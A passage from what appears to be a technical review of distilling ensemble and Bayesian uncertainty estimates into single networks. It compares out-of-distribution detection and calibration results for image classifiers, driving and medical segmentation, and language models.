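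Temperature scaling takes even less computation. It divides all logits by one number, which developers fit on held-out data to make the probabilities more accurate. With two classes, this can't change how the entropy ranks the inputs, but with many classes it can. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. On one image, two classes have a logit of 20 and the rest 0, so the two labels are about equally likely and the entropy is 0.69. On another, one class has a logit of 10 and the rest 0, so the network is 96% confident and the entropy is 0.48. A temperature of 1.5 reverses the ranking. The first entropy barely changes (0.70), but the second rises to 4.55 because the other 999 classes now share more than half of the probability.

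The second image had only weak support for its label, but the softmax score at a temperature of 1 did not show this. On ImageNet, the rescaling added 1.1 points on near OOD data and 2.4 on far OOD data. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it added less than a point. A student that beats an ordinary network by a point or two on ImageNet may therefore do no better than the same network with one extra parameter, the temperature, so comparisons should include the rescaled network.

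Another alternative to an ensemble is one larger network that uses the same computation. *probly* compares ten ResNet-50 networks with one ResNet-50, so it can't show how much of the ensemble's gain comes from disagreement and how much from a stronger predictor. Its active-learning test on CIFAR-10 suggests that the gain from a stronger predictor can be large. Ensembles given randomly chosen new training images matched a single network given the images on which its uncertainty was highest, so most of the ensembles' advantage did not depend on their uncertainty.

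The wide residual network that beat 100 VGG-16 networks at recognising Tiny ImageNet images as OOD is similar evidence, but it differed in architecture as well as size, and an ensemble of the wide networks did better still. A fair test would give the student, the larger network and the ensemble equal budgets. If the larger network did best, distilling it would be simpler, because there would be no spread in ensemble members' predictions to preserve.

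### Small training sets

Bayesian methods show their clearest advantage when labels are few. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained small convolutional networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits. They compared an ordinary network with a Bayesian one, which puts a Gaussian distribution on each weight, and sampled 500 networks from the Bayesian one. For CIFAR-10, they used 5,000 images and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and centred the Bayesian network's prior on the pretrained weights.

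The largest logit, one of the scores tested, keeps information about the overall level of the logits that the softmax removes. The Bayesian version averages the logits over the sampled networks and then takes the largest. If one network gives two classes the logits (5, 0) and another gives (0, 5), the average is (2.5, 2.5), so the disagreement lowers the largest logit from 5 to 2.5.

They also propose a distance score. It takes the distance from the input's logits to nearby training examples, adds the distance to the closest class, and subtracts the average distance to the other classes. An input at distance 1 from its own class and 10 from the others scores 1 + 1 − 10 = −8, while one at distance 5 from the closest class and 6 from the others scores 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. The table shows AUROCs in percent, averaged over four OOD sets for each data set:

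| Score | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | 46.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
| Entropy, averaged prediction | 85.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Mutual information | 86.7 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 68.7 |
| Largest logit, ordinary network | 41.4 | 50.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Largest averaged logit | 89.2 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 92.6 |
| Distance score, ordinary network | 84.9 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
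| Distance score, averaged logits | 90.4 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 90.9 |

Averaging raised the AUROC of the entropy by 39 points with 500 training digits and by 16 with 5,000. The ordinary network's entropy did worse than guessing because the network was more confident on characters from foreign alphabets than on digits. Part of the gain comes from better classification. After training on 500 digits, the Bayesian network classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary network 84.2%. With 5,000, the accuracies were within a point but the gap in detection remained, so accuracy can't explain all of it. But the ordinary network's own distance score reached an AUROC of 94.0% with 5,000 digits, within 2.4 points of the best Bayesian score, and took much less computation.

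On CIFAR-10 the gains were between 0.6 and 1.9 points for the same three scores, and plain nearest-neighbour distance got slightly worse with averaging. The network had been pretrained on more than a million ImageNet images, so it was not really learning from a small data set. Mutual information did much worse than everything else and was barely better than guessing on textures. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight, whereas the digit networks had a mixture of two. The objection that the prior decides where the networks disagree therefore applies in practice, and a student that accurately copied this teacher's mutual information would have been a bad detector.

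The study strengthens the case for Bayesian teachers where labels are scarce. But Vadera and colleagues found that such teachers are the hardest to copy, and Raina and Schmah trained no student. Their best scores suggest a simple target for one, the averaged logits. These are only $K$ numbers per input, so a student could learn to output them in one run, and its largest logit would reflect some of the teacher's disagreement without the student having to predict a Dirichlet distribution. It is an open question whether this student, or any other, would work away from the transfer inputs.

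### Methods that try to do without a student

Distillation would be unnecessary if a Bayesian network were compact enough to deploy. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, which Mame Diarra Touré and David Stephens presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, is one attempt to build such a network. According to McGill University's August 2026 announcement, its method used about 33 times fewer parameters in one experiment than a common method for estimating uncertainty, while keeping strong predictive performance. This saves memory and training computation, but a Bayesian network with few parameters may still need several runs for each prediction, which distillation avoids. The announcement includes no figures on OOD detection.

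The *probly* results suggest what can go wrong when ensemble members share most of their weights. SubEnsemble trains ten linear heads on one shared body, so it resembles a Hydra student without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information detected unfamiliar images no better than chance. All the heads learn the same labels from the same features, so little makes them differ. Hydra trains each head to match a different ensemble member and gives it more layers. This is a good argument for distillation because the teacher supplies diversity that the compact network did not develop alone. The Laplace approximation, which also starts from one trained network, did as well as the ensemble on ImageNet but slightly worse than a single network on CIFAR-10.

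Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, go further and build a credal set from one trained network without any retraining. They add a constant $t$ to the logit of one class on all training examples and measure how much less likely the training labels become. They keep every $t$ for which the likelihood stays above a chosen fraction of its original value, such as one half. These values form an interval from $t^-$ to $t^+$, whose ends a simple numerical search can find. For a new input to which the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the ends of the class interval follow from

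$$p_k(t) = \frac{e^{t} p_k}{1 - p_k + e^{t} p_k}$$

with $t = t^-$ and $t = t^+$. The procedure then repeats this for every class. It needs only the logits, so it works for large pretrained models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, where training an ensemble is out of the question. The intervals also have a clear meaning, as the probabilities one can reach without making the training data much less likely.

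Hofman, Löhr and colleagues report competitive OOD detection with much less computation. In *probly*, which all five of them helped to develop, the method came second to last on ImageNet. The formula may explain this result. The limits $t^-$ and $t^+$ come from the training data and are the same for every new input, so the intervals depend on the input only through its softmax probabilities. *One Toolbox for Many Kinds of Uncertainty* (2026), a summary of *probly* from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, lists credal sets among the representations that can separate ignorance from noise, but this method's credal set holds no more information about the input than the single probability vector behind it. Inputs A and B from the two-member example would get the same intervals if the network gave both (0.5, 0.5).

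The entropy gap can make matters worse. With two classes and $t$ ranging from −0.5 to 0.5, a probability of 0.5 gives a class interval of 0.38 to 0.62, but the entropy is nearly flat there, so the gap is only 0.03. The gap is 0.21 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.99. A detector that uses this gap as its epistemic score therefore treats an input on which the network is completely undecided as more familiar than one on which it is 99% sure. A distilled credal student learns its interval widths separately, so two inputs with the same softmax probabilities can have intervals of different widths.

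## Studies in driving, robotics and medical imaging

In driving, robotics and medical imaging, the main reason to distil is speed. The usual task is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road, car or tumour to every pixel of an image. A monitor must also estimate the uncertainty of each pixel before the next image arrives. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation*, ran a dropout network 50 times on each small street image, which took 1.6 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres in that time. Their distilled student took 0.078 seconds, during which the car would travel about one metre.

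Newer papers address the same problem without distilling an ensemble. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes repeated runs and multiple models as too demanding for the small computers in cars and robots. *SegWithU* (2026) makes the same point about medical images, where three-dimensional scans multiply the computation. Both propose methods that need only one run, as alternatives to distillation.

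### Calibration error and sparsification error

Studies in these fields rarely report an AUROC for unfamiliar images. Most report the expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_G$ by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{|B_g|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_g) - \mathrm{conf}(B_g)\big|$$

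Suppose a model is 90% confident on 100 pixels and gets 80 right, and is 60% confident on another 300 and gets 180 right. The first bin holds a quarter of the pixels and has a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. The second bin has no gap, so the calibration error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

The sparsification error measures how well a model's uncertainty identifies the pixels with the largest errors. Researchers remove pixels one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and track the average error of those that remain. They then repeat this with the pixels sorted by true error, which gives the best possible curve. The sparsification error is the area between the two curves. For example, suppose four pixels have errors of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. If the model is most uncertain about the second, removing one pixel leaves an average error of 0.33, while the ideal order leaves 0.17.

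A model can be well calibrated even if its uncertainty doesn't rank pixels by how likely they are to be wrong. For example, a network that gives every pixel a confidence of 90% and is right on 90% of them has no calibration error, but it can't rank the pixels because they all have the same uncertainty.

### Students of dropout networks

Robotics research had already used averaged logits, the simple distillation target that Raina and Schmah's results suggest. In *Dropout Distillation for Efficiently Estimating Model Confidence*, Gurau, Bewley and Posner (2018) ran a dropout network 100 times on each CIFAR-10 training image, then trained a student of the same architecture on the average logits and the true labels. The student, which they called a distilled dropout network, needs only one run per image. It classified 90.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 88.3% for the teacher with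 100 dropout runs and 86.7% for the teacher with a single run and no dropout.

The study used a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The student scored 0.093, the single run 0.968 and the 100 runs 0.033. Distillation removed most of the single run's miscalibration, but the student's error was still almost three times that of the 100 runs. The student gave a confidence above 95% to 38% of the images, compared with 77% for the single run, and was slightly underconfident.

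Gurau and colleagues also fine-tuned two object detectors for everyday photographs, using ten dropout runs per image. Squared calibration error fell from 1.638 to 0.757 for the smaller detector, while its precision stayed at 0.292. When the dropout runs missed a labelled object, the researchers set the student's target to a uniform distribution over the classes, so part of the student's uncertainty came from this rule and not from the teacher. They left testing the students on out-of-distribution images to future work, and noted that the student is still a point estimate and may not be as uncertain as a Bayesian model on inputs where it should be.

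Shen and colleagues wanted the student to keep the spread of the teacher's predictions. Their student predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. At test time it runs once, then draws 50 sets of logits from these distributions and passes them through the softmax. These last two steps add little computation. For depth estimation, the student directly predicts each pixel's distance and the variance of that distance. The student was 18 to 20 times faster than 50 dropout runs on segmentation and 40 to 46 times faster on depth.

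The table shows its calibration error in thousandths and then its sparsification error in hundredths. CamVid contains street scenes, and Pascal VOC contains photographs of common objects.

| Data and teacher | Best single network | Teacher | Student that learns the spread | Student that learns only the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid, 50 dropout runs | – | 3.78 / 1.47 | 2.23 / 1.60 | 6.73 / 2.59 |
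| Pascal VOC, 50 dropout runs | – | 62.7 / 4.35 | 59.0 / 3.82 | 67.5 / 4.86 |
| CamVid, five networks | 8.27 / 4.46 | 5.42 / 3.02 | 2.96 / 1.91 | – |

The student of a deep ensemble had a calibration error of 2.96 on CamVid, compared with 5.42 for the ensemble. The student trained on the true labels as well as the ensemble's predictions, and Shen and colleagues believe it was better calibrated because it departed from those predictions. On indoor depth images, the student matched the ensemble's calibration but kept only a third of the ensemble's advantage over a single network in sparsification error.

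A comparable dropout teacher scored 3.67 and 1.63 on CamVid, better than the ensemble on both measures, and its student was slightly better than the ensemble's. Shen and colleagues attribute the difference between the students to the difficulty of learning a distribution from only five predictions, but the difference in teacher quality could also explain it.

They also randomly changed the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation of the student's training images, because the teacher had overfitted the originals and made overconfident predictions on them. On CamVid, these changes lowered the student's calibration error from 4.63 to 2.86 and its sparsification error from 2.19 to 1.60. Training the teacher on the altered images did not improve it, so the gain came from training the student on the teacher's predictions for images the teacher had not memorised. This supports the earlier finding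 that the transfer set matters.

### Students of ensembles

Holder and Shafique (2021), in *Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Distillation*, trained 25 segmentation networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 labelled classes. Their student has a second output that predicts the standard deviation of the 25 probabilities for each pixel and class. The standard deviation measures how much the networks disagree, and in the two-member example it is 0 on input A and 0.49 on input B. Holder and Shafique say the extra output adds little computation but give no timings.

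The student's average uncertainty was close to the teacher's, at 0.104 compared with 0.111, but it varied less between classes. Pixels of trains, which are rare in the data, had an average uncertainty of 0.257 under the teacher and 0.127 under the student. For vegetation, which is easy to recognise, the values were 0.028 and 0.055. The teacher's uncertainty was therefore about nine times as high for trains as for vegetation, while the student's was only about twice as high, which leaves less room to place a threshold.

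*DUDES* (Landgraf, Wursthorn and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler target. Its student learns one number per pixel, the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across an ensemble of ten networks. This worked better. The teacher's uncertainty was 7.8 times as high for trains as for vegetation, and the student's was 6.3 times as high. In 17 of the 19 classes, the student's average uncertainty was within 0.03 of the teacher's. The student ran 11.7 times faster than the ensemble, and the extra output added only 257 parameters to an ordinary network.

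They also removed the most uncertain pixels and measured segmentation quality on the rest by the overlap between predicted and true regions. With no pixels removed, the overlap was 73.8% for the student and 71.3% for the teacher. This difference had little to do with distillation, because the student had been pretrained on ImageNet and the ensemble members had not, and an ordinary network with the same pretraining reached 73.7%. With 70% of the pixels removed, the overlap was 89.6% for the student and 92.5% for the teacher. With 80% removed, it was 99.2% for the student and 95.9% for the teacher.

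Comparing a student only with its teacher can hide a weak teacher. In *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation*, Fadugba, Manescu and colleagues (2025) distilled an ensemble of five networks that trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. They conclude that the student's calibration closely matches the ensemble's. On the larger of their two data sets, the calibration error was 0.0065 for the student and 0.0068 for the ensemble, but an ordinary network had a lower error of 0.0063. The student did keep half of the ensemble's gain in negative log-likelihood on that set. On the smaller set, which has only 20 test images, the ensemble was worse than the ordinary network in both calibration and segmentation. The student was better than both, and Monte Carlo dropout did better still.

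Ensembles may also be a poor choice of teacher for road scenes. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) evaluates a mixture of experts, in which a small network sets the weight of each of several specialised networks for each input. The mixture's uncertainty was more reliable than an ensemble's on out-of-distribution data. The comparison measured how well certainty corresponded to correct predictions, so it does not show that the model can recognise unfamiliar scenes.

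### Errors in familiar scenes and unfamiliar scenes

Errors in familiar scenes are fairly predictable and cluster at the borders between objects, on thin structures such as poles and in rare classes. The training images contain many such pixels, so the student learns the teacher's uncertainty about them directly. Developers can also evaluate students and choose between them on labelled validation images. A low sparsification error on those images shows that the student has learned where the task is hard.

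A student network can score well on validation images and still be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object. Suppose a street image has 1,000 pixels, of which 100 lie on object borders, and the student makes all its errors on those 100 pixels and is uncertain only there. Its sparsification error is then close to zero. If a sofa on the road later covers 50 pixels, the student may label them all as road with high confidence. The developers could not have predicted this from the validation scores, because no validation image contained anything like the sofa.

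The two tasks can also require opposite answers. If a network labels every pixel of a foggy street correctly, an error predictor should flag nothing, but a monitor for changed conditions should raise an alarm. Conversely, border pixels are uncertain in every ordinary image. If a threshold flags 5% of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a normal Cityscapes image, an unknown object of 10,000 pixels will make up less than a tenth of the flagged area even if the student flags all of it. Landgraf and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified and out-of-distribution pixels can both exceed the same threshold.

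### Three of six studies tested real shift

Six of the studies in this section trained a student to estimate uncertainty, counting a medical test in the appendix of Wang and colleagues' credal distillation paper. Three of the six tested the student on real shift, meaning images from other cameras, places or hospitals, or objects absent from training. None of the three reports an AUROC for detecting the shifted images or unknown objects.

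| Study | Teacher | Speed gain | Test under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurau and colleagues | 100 dropout runs | One run instead of 100 | None |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 dropout runs, or five networks | 18 to 46 times (dropout) | Real: other cities, withheld classes |
| Holder and Shafique | 25 networks | One run instead of 25 | Real: another driving data set. Synthetic: fog and rain |
| Landgraf and colleagues | Ten networks | 11.7 times | Synthetic: fog and rain |
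| Fadugba and colleagues | Five networks | One run instead of five | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Five networks | About five times on CIFAR-10 | Real: unseen scanners and hospitals |

Shen and colleagues tested their CamVid-trained models on Cityscapes without training either on Cityscapes images. Both did poorly, but the student of the dropout network beat its teacher on every measure. The researchers suggest that learning from the teacher's softer predictions made the student less confident, but they leave the cause open. The test does not show whether the student's uncertainty could have revealed the change of city.

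Their other test was closer to OOD detection. They excluded pedestrians and cyclists from training and compared the mutual information on pixels of these classes with that on familiar classes. The student separated the two distributions more than the teacher did, and its uncertainty about the unknown classes also rose more than the teacher's, relative to a model trained on all classes. This is the best evidence in these studies that a student can flag unknown objects. The evidence would be weaker if the training images still contained pedestrians and only their labels were missing, because the student could then have learned the teacher's predictions on those pixels, and the classes would not have been new to it.

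Holder and Shafique tried to detect whole images from outside the training distribution. They used Cityscapes images with synthetic fog or rain and photographs from A2D2, a driving data set recorded by Audi. The student's segmentation overlap fell from 68% on ordinary Cityscapes images to 59% in fog, 35% in rain and 34% on A2D2. Detection depended heavily on how they combined two million pixel uncertainties into one score per image. The median worked better than the mean or the minimum. The maximum was misleading because it was usually lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

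They suspect that the student is less sure of its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar images and therefore rarely outputs extreme values. Its compressed range on familiar classes suggests a similar tendency. The maximum is also a fragile score because a single border pixel can set it. The formula they finally chose separated the images better than any of these statistics. It placed rain and A2D2 images far from the training distribution, while fog images overlapped it. They seem to have chosen the formula using the same images on which they report its performance, so it may do worse on new data. They also do not compare it with the teacher or with softmax confidence, so the test doesn't measure how much distillation contributed.

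Landgraf and colleagues tested a student and its teacher on Cityscapes images with three levels of synthetic fog and three of rain. The student segmented all six sets better than the teacher, but underestimated the teacher's uncertainty more and more as the weather got worse. This fits the theory that distillation does not constrain a student to match its teacher on inputs far from the transfer set. It is also a problem for a monitor, which needs uncertainty to rise with the severity of the shift. Landgraf and colleagues propose distilling with held-out images or more varied augmentation to close the gap. Synthetic weather is only a partial test, because the streets, the camera and the objects remain the same.

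### A student on slides from new hospitals

Wang and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks and its credal student to tell tumour tissue from normal tissue in Camelyon17, a set of 50 microscope slides of breast-cancer patients' lymph nodes from five medical centres in the Netherlands. The training slides came from three centres that all use scanners from one manufacturer. The out-of-distribution slides came from the other two centres, which use scanners from two other manufacturers, so both the hospital and the scanner were new to the networks.

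With two classes, the credal set reduces to an interval for the probability of a tumour, from $\underline{p}$ to $\overline{p}$. Epistemic uncertainty is the width of the interval, and total uncertainty is the smaller of $1 - \underline{p}$ and $\overline{p}$. For example, an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.3 and a total uncertainty of 0.6. If the interval shrinks to the point 0.5, epistemic uncertainty is 0 and total uncertainty is 0.5.

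They scored the models by rejecting the most uncertain cases first and measuring the accuracy on the rest, balanced between the two classes. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, in percent:

| Slides | Uncertainty | Credal student | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scanners | Epistemic | 97.71 | 97.43 |
| Familiar scanners | Total | 97.67 | 97.65 |
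| New scanners | Epistemic | 97.12 | 95.92 |
| New scanners | Total | 97.12 | 96.61 |

On familiar scanners, the student and the ensemble performed almost equally. On new scanners, the student led by 0.5 points when each model used its better score, about twice the spread over the five runs. A laboratory that sends uncertain cases to a pathologist would benefit because the student's uncertainty remained useful after the change of scanner. However, the comparison includes no ordinary network or mean-distilled student, so it is unclear whether the intervals explain the result.

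The curve also mixes accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty, and slides from new scanners are evaluated as a separate test set. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether uncertainty was higher on those slides than on familiar ones. The student's uncertainty might reliably identify which tissue samples the student gets wrong at a new hospital without indicating that the scanner has changed.

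## Studies with language models

Few developers can train five copies of a model with billions of weights or run all five on every request, so distillation could save more computation in language models than in image classifiers. Text also changes what the student has to learn and which inputs count as unfamiliar.

### Long answers and a vast training set

An image classifier picks one class from a fixed list. A language model writes its answer token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

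$$P(y \mid x, \theta) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x, \theta)$$

An answer of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000 can take about $10^{92}$ forms, so nobody can compute its entropy exactly. Researchers estimate it from samples and token probabilities, as Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) explain in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*.

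Distillation usually works token by token too. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) notes that in translation this makes it hard to transfer the ensemble's behavior over whole sentences, because the teacher's probabilities for each token depend on the correct text up to that point and ignore what comes later. When generating text, the student continues its own output rather than the correct text, so one odd word can lead it to a context that no distillation example covered.

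High entropy is also normal for text. An English sentence often has several good German translations, and the model divides its probability among them. Ryabinin and colleagues tested translation models on scrambled sentences, speech transcripts and source text in the wrong language. They suggest that a translation model's entropy might be high whether or not the domain has shifted, because the model chooses from so many possible outputs.

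The training distribution is also harder to define for a language model than for an image classifier. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 50,000 known training images, but a language model is pretrained on a large share of public text, and its users often can't find out which texts. Most studies therefore define OOD relative to the small data set used for fine-tuning. By that definition, a film review is OOD for a model fine-tuned on product reviews, even though its pretraining data almost certainly included film reviews.

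Sampling all the weights is impractical at this scale, so many Bayesian methods use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and adds the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. At rank 8, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights needs 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the posterior covers only those. Other methods ask one model the same question in several wordings, or sample several answers to it. Repeated answers from one set of weights measure only how that model spreads its probability, which the entropy formula counts as aleatoric. There is no spread if the model invents the same answer every time.

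### Translation students that model the logits

The Dirichlet loss breaks down when there are many classes, and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is an extreme case. Fathullah and colleagues therefore train the student to predict a distribution over the teacher's logits. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary it outputs a centre $\mu_k$ and a scale $\sigma_k$ of a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. The loss for one member with logit $z_k$ is

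$$\frac{|z_k - \mu_k|}{\sigma_k} + \ln \sigma_k$$

The best centre is the median of the members' values, and the best scale is their average distance from it. If three members give −1, −2 and −6, the student should output a centre of −2 and a scale of 1.67. An outlier has the same effect on the centre whether it is 4 or 40 away, so very unlikely tokens can't dominate training as they do under the Dirichlet loss.

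The logits need one correction first, because a loss on raw logits would treat the pairs (2, 0) and (12, 10) as a large disagreement even though they give identical probabilities. Fathullah and colleagues subtract the logarithm of the summed exponentials from each logit, which turns both pairs into (−0.127, −2.127). These values are log-probabilities, so the student in effect learns how log-probabilities vary between members.

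They first tried the method on 3,000 points from three overlapping clusters, with an ensemble of ten small networks. Training the Dirichlet student diverged, while the Laplace student reproduced the class boundaries but with lower confidence than the ensemble. They attribute this to the Laplace distribution's long tails and to the fact that maximum likelihood tends to fit too wide a distribution.

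The main test used English–German translation models trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs. The students matched deep ensembles in translation quality on familiar text and beat them at OOD detection by up to about 10% in AUROC. The students tend to overestimate the spread of the ensemble members' predictions, which may contribute to their better detection. The same may be true of the Dirichlet students that beat their teachers on images.

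### A teacher made of prompts

Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, distilled a teacher that consists of one model, Mistral 7B, and several prompts. The teacher uses Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, a method that gives the model the same text with 10 to 20 differently worded instructions and averages its answers. A small set of labelled examples determines how much each prompt counts in the average. The model's own weights do not change.

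The students started from the same model and were trained with LoRA on 10,000 positive or negative Amazon reviews. Each student received only the highest-weighted prompt but was trained to match the teacher's predictions for all the prompts. One student output ordinary softmax probabilities and the other a Dirichlet distribution. The Dirichlet student processed the 5,000 test reviews in 252 seconds, while the teacher took 4,336.

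Nemani and colleagues then tested whether uncertainty separated Amazon reviews from film review sentences (SST2), YouTube comments and Yahoo Answers questions. The table gives AUROCs in percent for total, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, in that order. The softmax student has an AUROC only for total uncertainty.

| OOD data | Prompt teacher | Softmax student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
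| SST2 | 40 / 47 / 39 | 45 | 82 / 82 / 82 |
| YouTube | 86 / 89 / 85 | 92 | 96 / 90 / 99 |
| Yahoo | 90 / 92 / 90 | 83 | 100 / 95 / 100 |

The Dirichlet student beat its teacher in every comparison. Nemani and colleagues argue that knowledge transfer cannot explain this, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly could not surpass it. They say the gain can only be a side effect of either the distillation process, with its early stopping, or the model's structure, since a Dirichlet output has a regularising effect. Early stopping ended training when the likelihood of the true labels stopped improving, so the labels influenced which version of the student they kept.

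The student's average uncertainties support their explanation. On YouTube comments, the student's total uncertainty was 0.60 nats, compared with the teacher's 0.25, but its epistemic uncertainty was 0.03, compared with the teacher's 0.08. The student therefore understated the disagreement, and its extra uncertainty was all aleatoric.

The form of the output encourages this. The student computes each Dirichlet parameter as 1 plus a positive number, so with two classes it can't be more spread out than Dir(1, 1). At that limit, epistemic uncertainty is only 0.193, so this student could not represent the strong disagreement on input B in the two-member example.

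The test data also make the results hard to interpret. Yahoo Answers has ten classes, so entropy can reach 2.30, while on Amazon it can't exceed 0.69. The student's average entropy on Yahoo was 2.16. A threshold of 0.69 would have flagged many Yahoo questions just because they had ten possible labels. SST2 has the opposite problem, because it has the same task as Amazon and differs only in style. With prompt weights fitted to each data set, the teacher classified 95.5% of SST2 sentences and 95.9% of Amazon reviews correctly, so there was little reason for its uncertainty to be higher on SST2.

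Unlike the students, the teacher was also never trained on Amazon reviews, so there was no reason to expect it to treat them as familiar. Nemani and colleagues used a second teacher that was fine-tuned and sampled its weights with a Laplace approximation, and it detected SST2 better than the prompt ensemble did. But they report OOD results only for students of the prompt ensemble, and none for a model fine-tuned on the labels alone. The study therefore shows that a fine-tuned Dirichlet model can be a good detector, but not that the teacher is the reason.

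Their calibration results can't fill the gap either, because a student can be well calibrated without having learned anything about how its teacher's predictions spread. In one variant of the Dirichlet student, they fixed the concentration at five times the number of classes, so the epistemic value depended only on the average prediction. This variant had the best calibration on SST2 and YouTube.

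### Bayesian fine-tuning, with and without distillation

Teachers that sample LoRA weights are closer to the Bayesian ideal, and recent work has tested them on unfamiliar text. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026), mutual information separated three sentiment data sets from news articles with AUROCs of 79% to 81%, and news articles from film reviews with 83% to 90%. The comparison excludes the ordinary fine-tuned model because it has no posterior. Without that model's softmax entropy as a baseline, the results don't show how much the posterior added. The method samples logits from a Gaussian approximation, which takes no further passes through the network, so there is much less reason to distil.

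*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) compares ordinary and Bayesian adapters trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The ordinary adapter's entropy was often close to zero. The Bayesian adapter was less certain and better at detecting sentences from other data sets, mostly through the aleatoric part of its uncertainty. The same was true of Nemani and colleagues' Dirichlet student. Mutual information is therefore not reliably the best score for language models, even before distillation.

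Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) distilled such a teacher in *Dist2ill*. It puts a Gaussian distribution on the LoRA weights of Llama-3.1-8B and averages ten samples per question. The student learns only that average. The researchers fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, then tested them on other science questions. The table gives calibration error and then accuracy, both in percent.

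| Questions | Bayesian teacher | Student | Ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 2.9 / 87.6 | 2.6 / 88.2 | 9.8 / 87.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (small shift) | 5.6 / 79.8 | 5.5 / 78.4 | 14.5 / 81.5 |
| ARC-Easy (small shift) | 2.5 / 87.1 | 4.9 / 84.8 | 10.8 / 86.8 |
| College chemistry (large shift) | 16.7 / 42.7 | 13.7 / 39.6 | 32.5 / 45.8 |
| College physics (large shift) | 12.8 / 44.8 | 15.7 / 39.6 | 38.4 / 42.4 |

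The student kept most of the teacher's calibration under shift and ran once instead of ten times. Zhao and colleagues report calibration, likelihood and accuracy here, but not an AUROC for detecting the shifted questions. Their figures still put bounds on the student's confidence, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error. The student's average confidence was at least 85.6% on familiar questions and at most 53.3% on chemistry. The corresponding bounds for the ordinary model are 78.1% and 78.3%, which don't establish whether its confidence fell.

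A drop of more than 30 points would be a useful warning, but it may reflect difficulty instead of unfamiliarity. College chemistry is hard, and the student model might be just as unsure about hard questions of a familiar kind. A test of OOD detection would need to include easy unfamiliar questions and hard familiar ones.

Zhao and colleagues also distilled open-ended answers. They sampled many chains of reasoning from a model, counted how often each final answer came up, and trained the same model to write several solutions in one pass. A small added layer estimates the probability of each solution. On 500 mathematics problems, the student of a 4-billion-weight model had a calibration error of 9.0%, compared with 16.4% for one ordinary answer and 3.2% for 100 samples. On harder competition problems its error was 40.2%, against 19.5% for the 100 samples. All the samples came from one set of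 weights, so the student learned nothing about epistemic uncertainty.

### Small drafts that track a large model

Many systems already run small language models next to a large one. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which speeds up writing. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts $q_1, \dots, q_K$ to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty for each token. With $q_{\text{mix}}$ as the drafts' average and $p_T$ as the large model's averaged prediction, the estimate is

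$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, q_{\text{mix}}) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, p_T)$$

The sum measures how much the drafts disagree with one another, and the last term measures how far their average is from the large model's prediction. Suppose two drafts give a token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and every version of the large model gives (0.9, 0.1). The true epistemic uncertainty is zero, but the estimate is 0.102 + 0.154 = 0.256. The formula assumes that the drafts behave like samples from the large model's posterior, so a draft that is merely weak also raises the estimate.

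The large model had 8 billion weights. To imitate a posterior, the researchers added random low-rank noise to these weights, creating three versions of the model. They trained six drafts of 3 billion weights each and averaged them in pairs, with each pair imitating one version. Each draft learned from a separate part of the large model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

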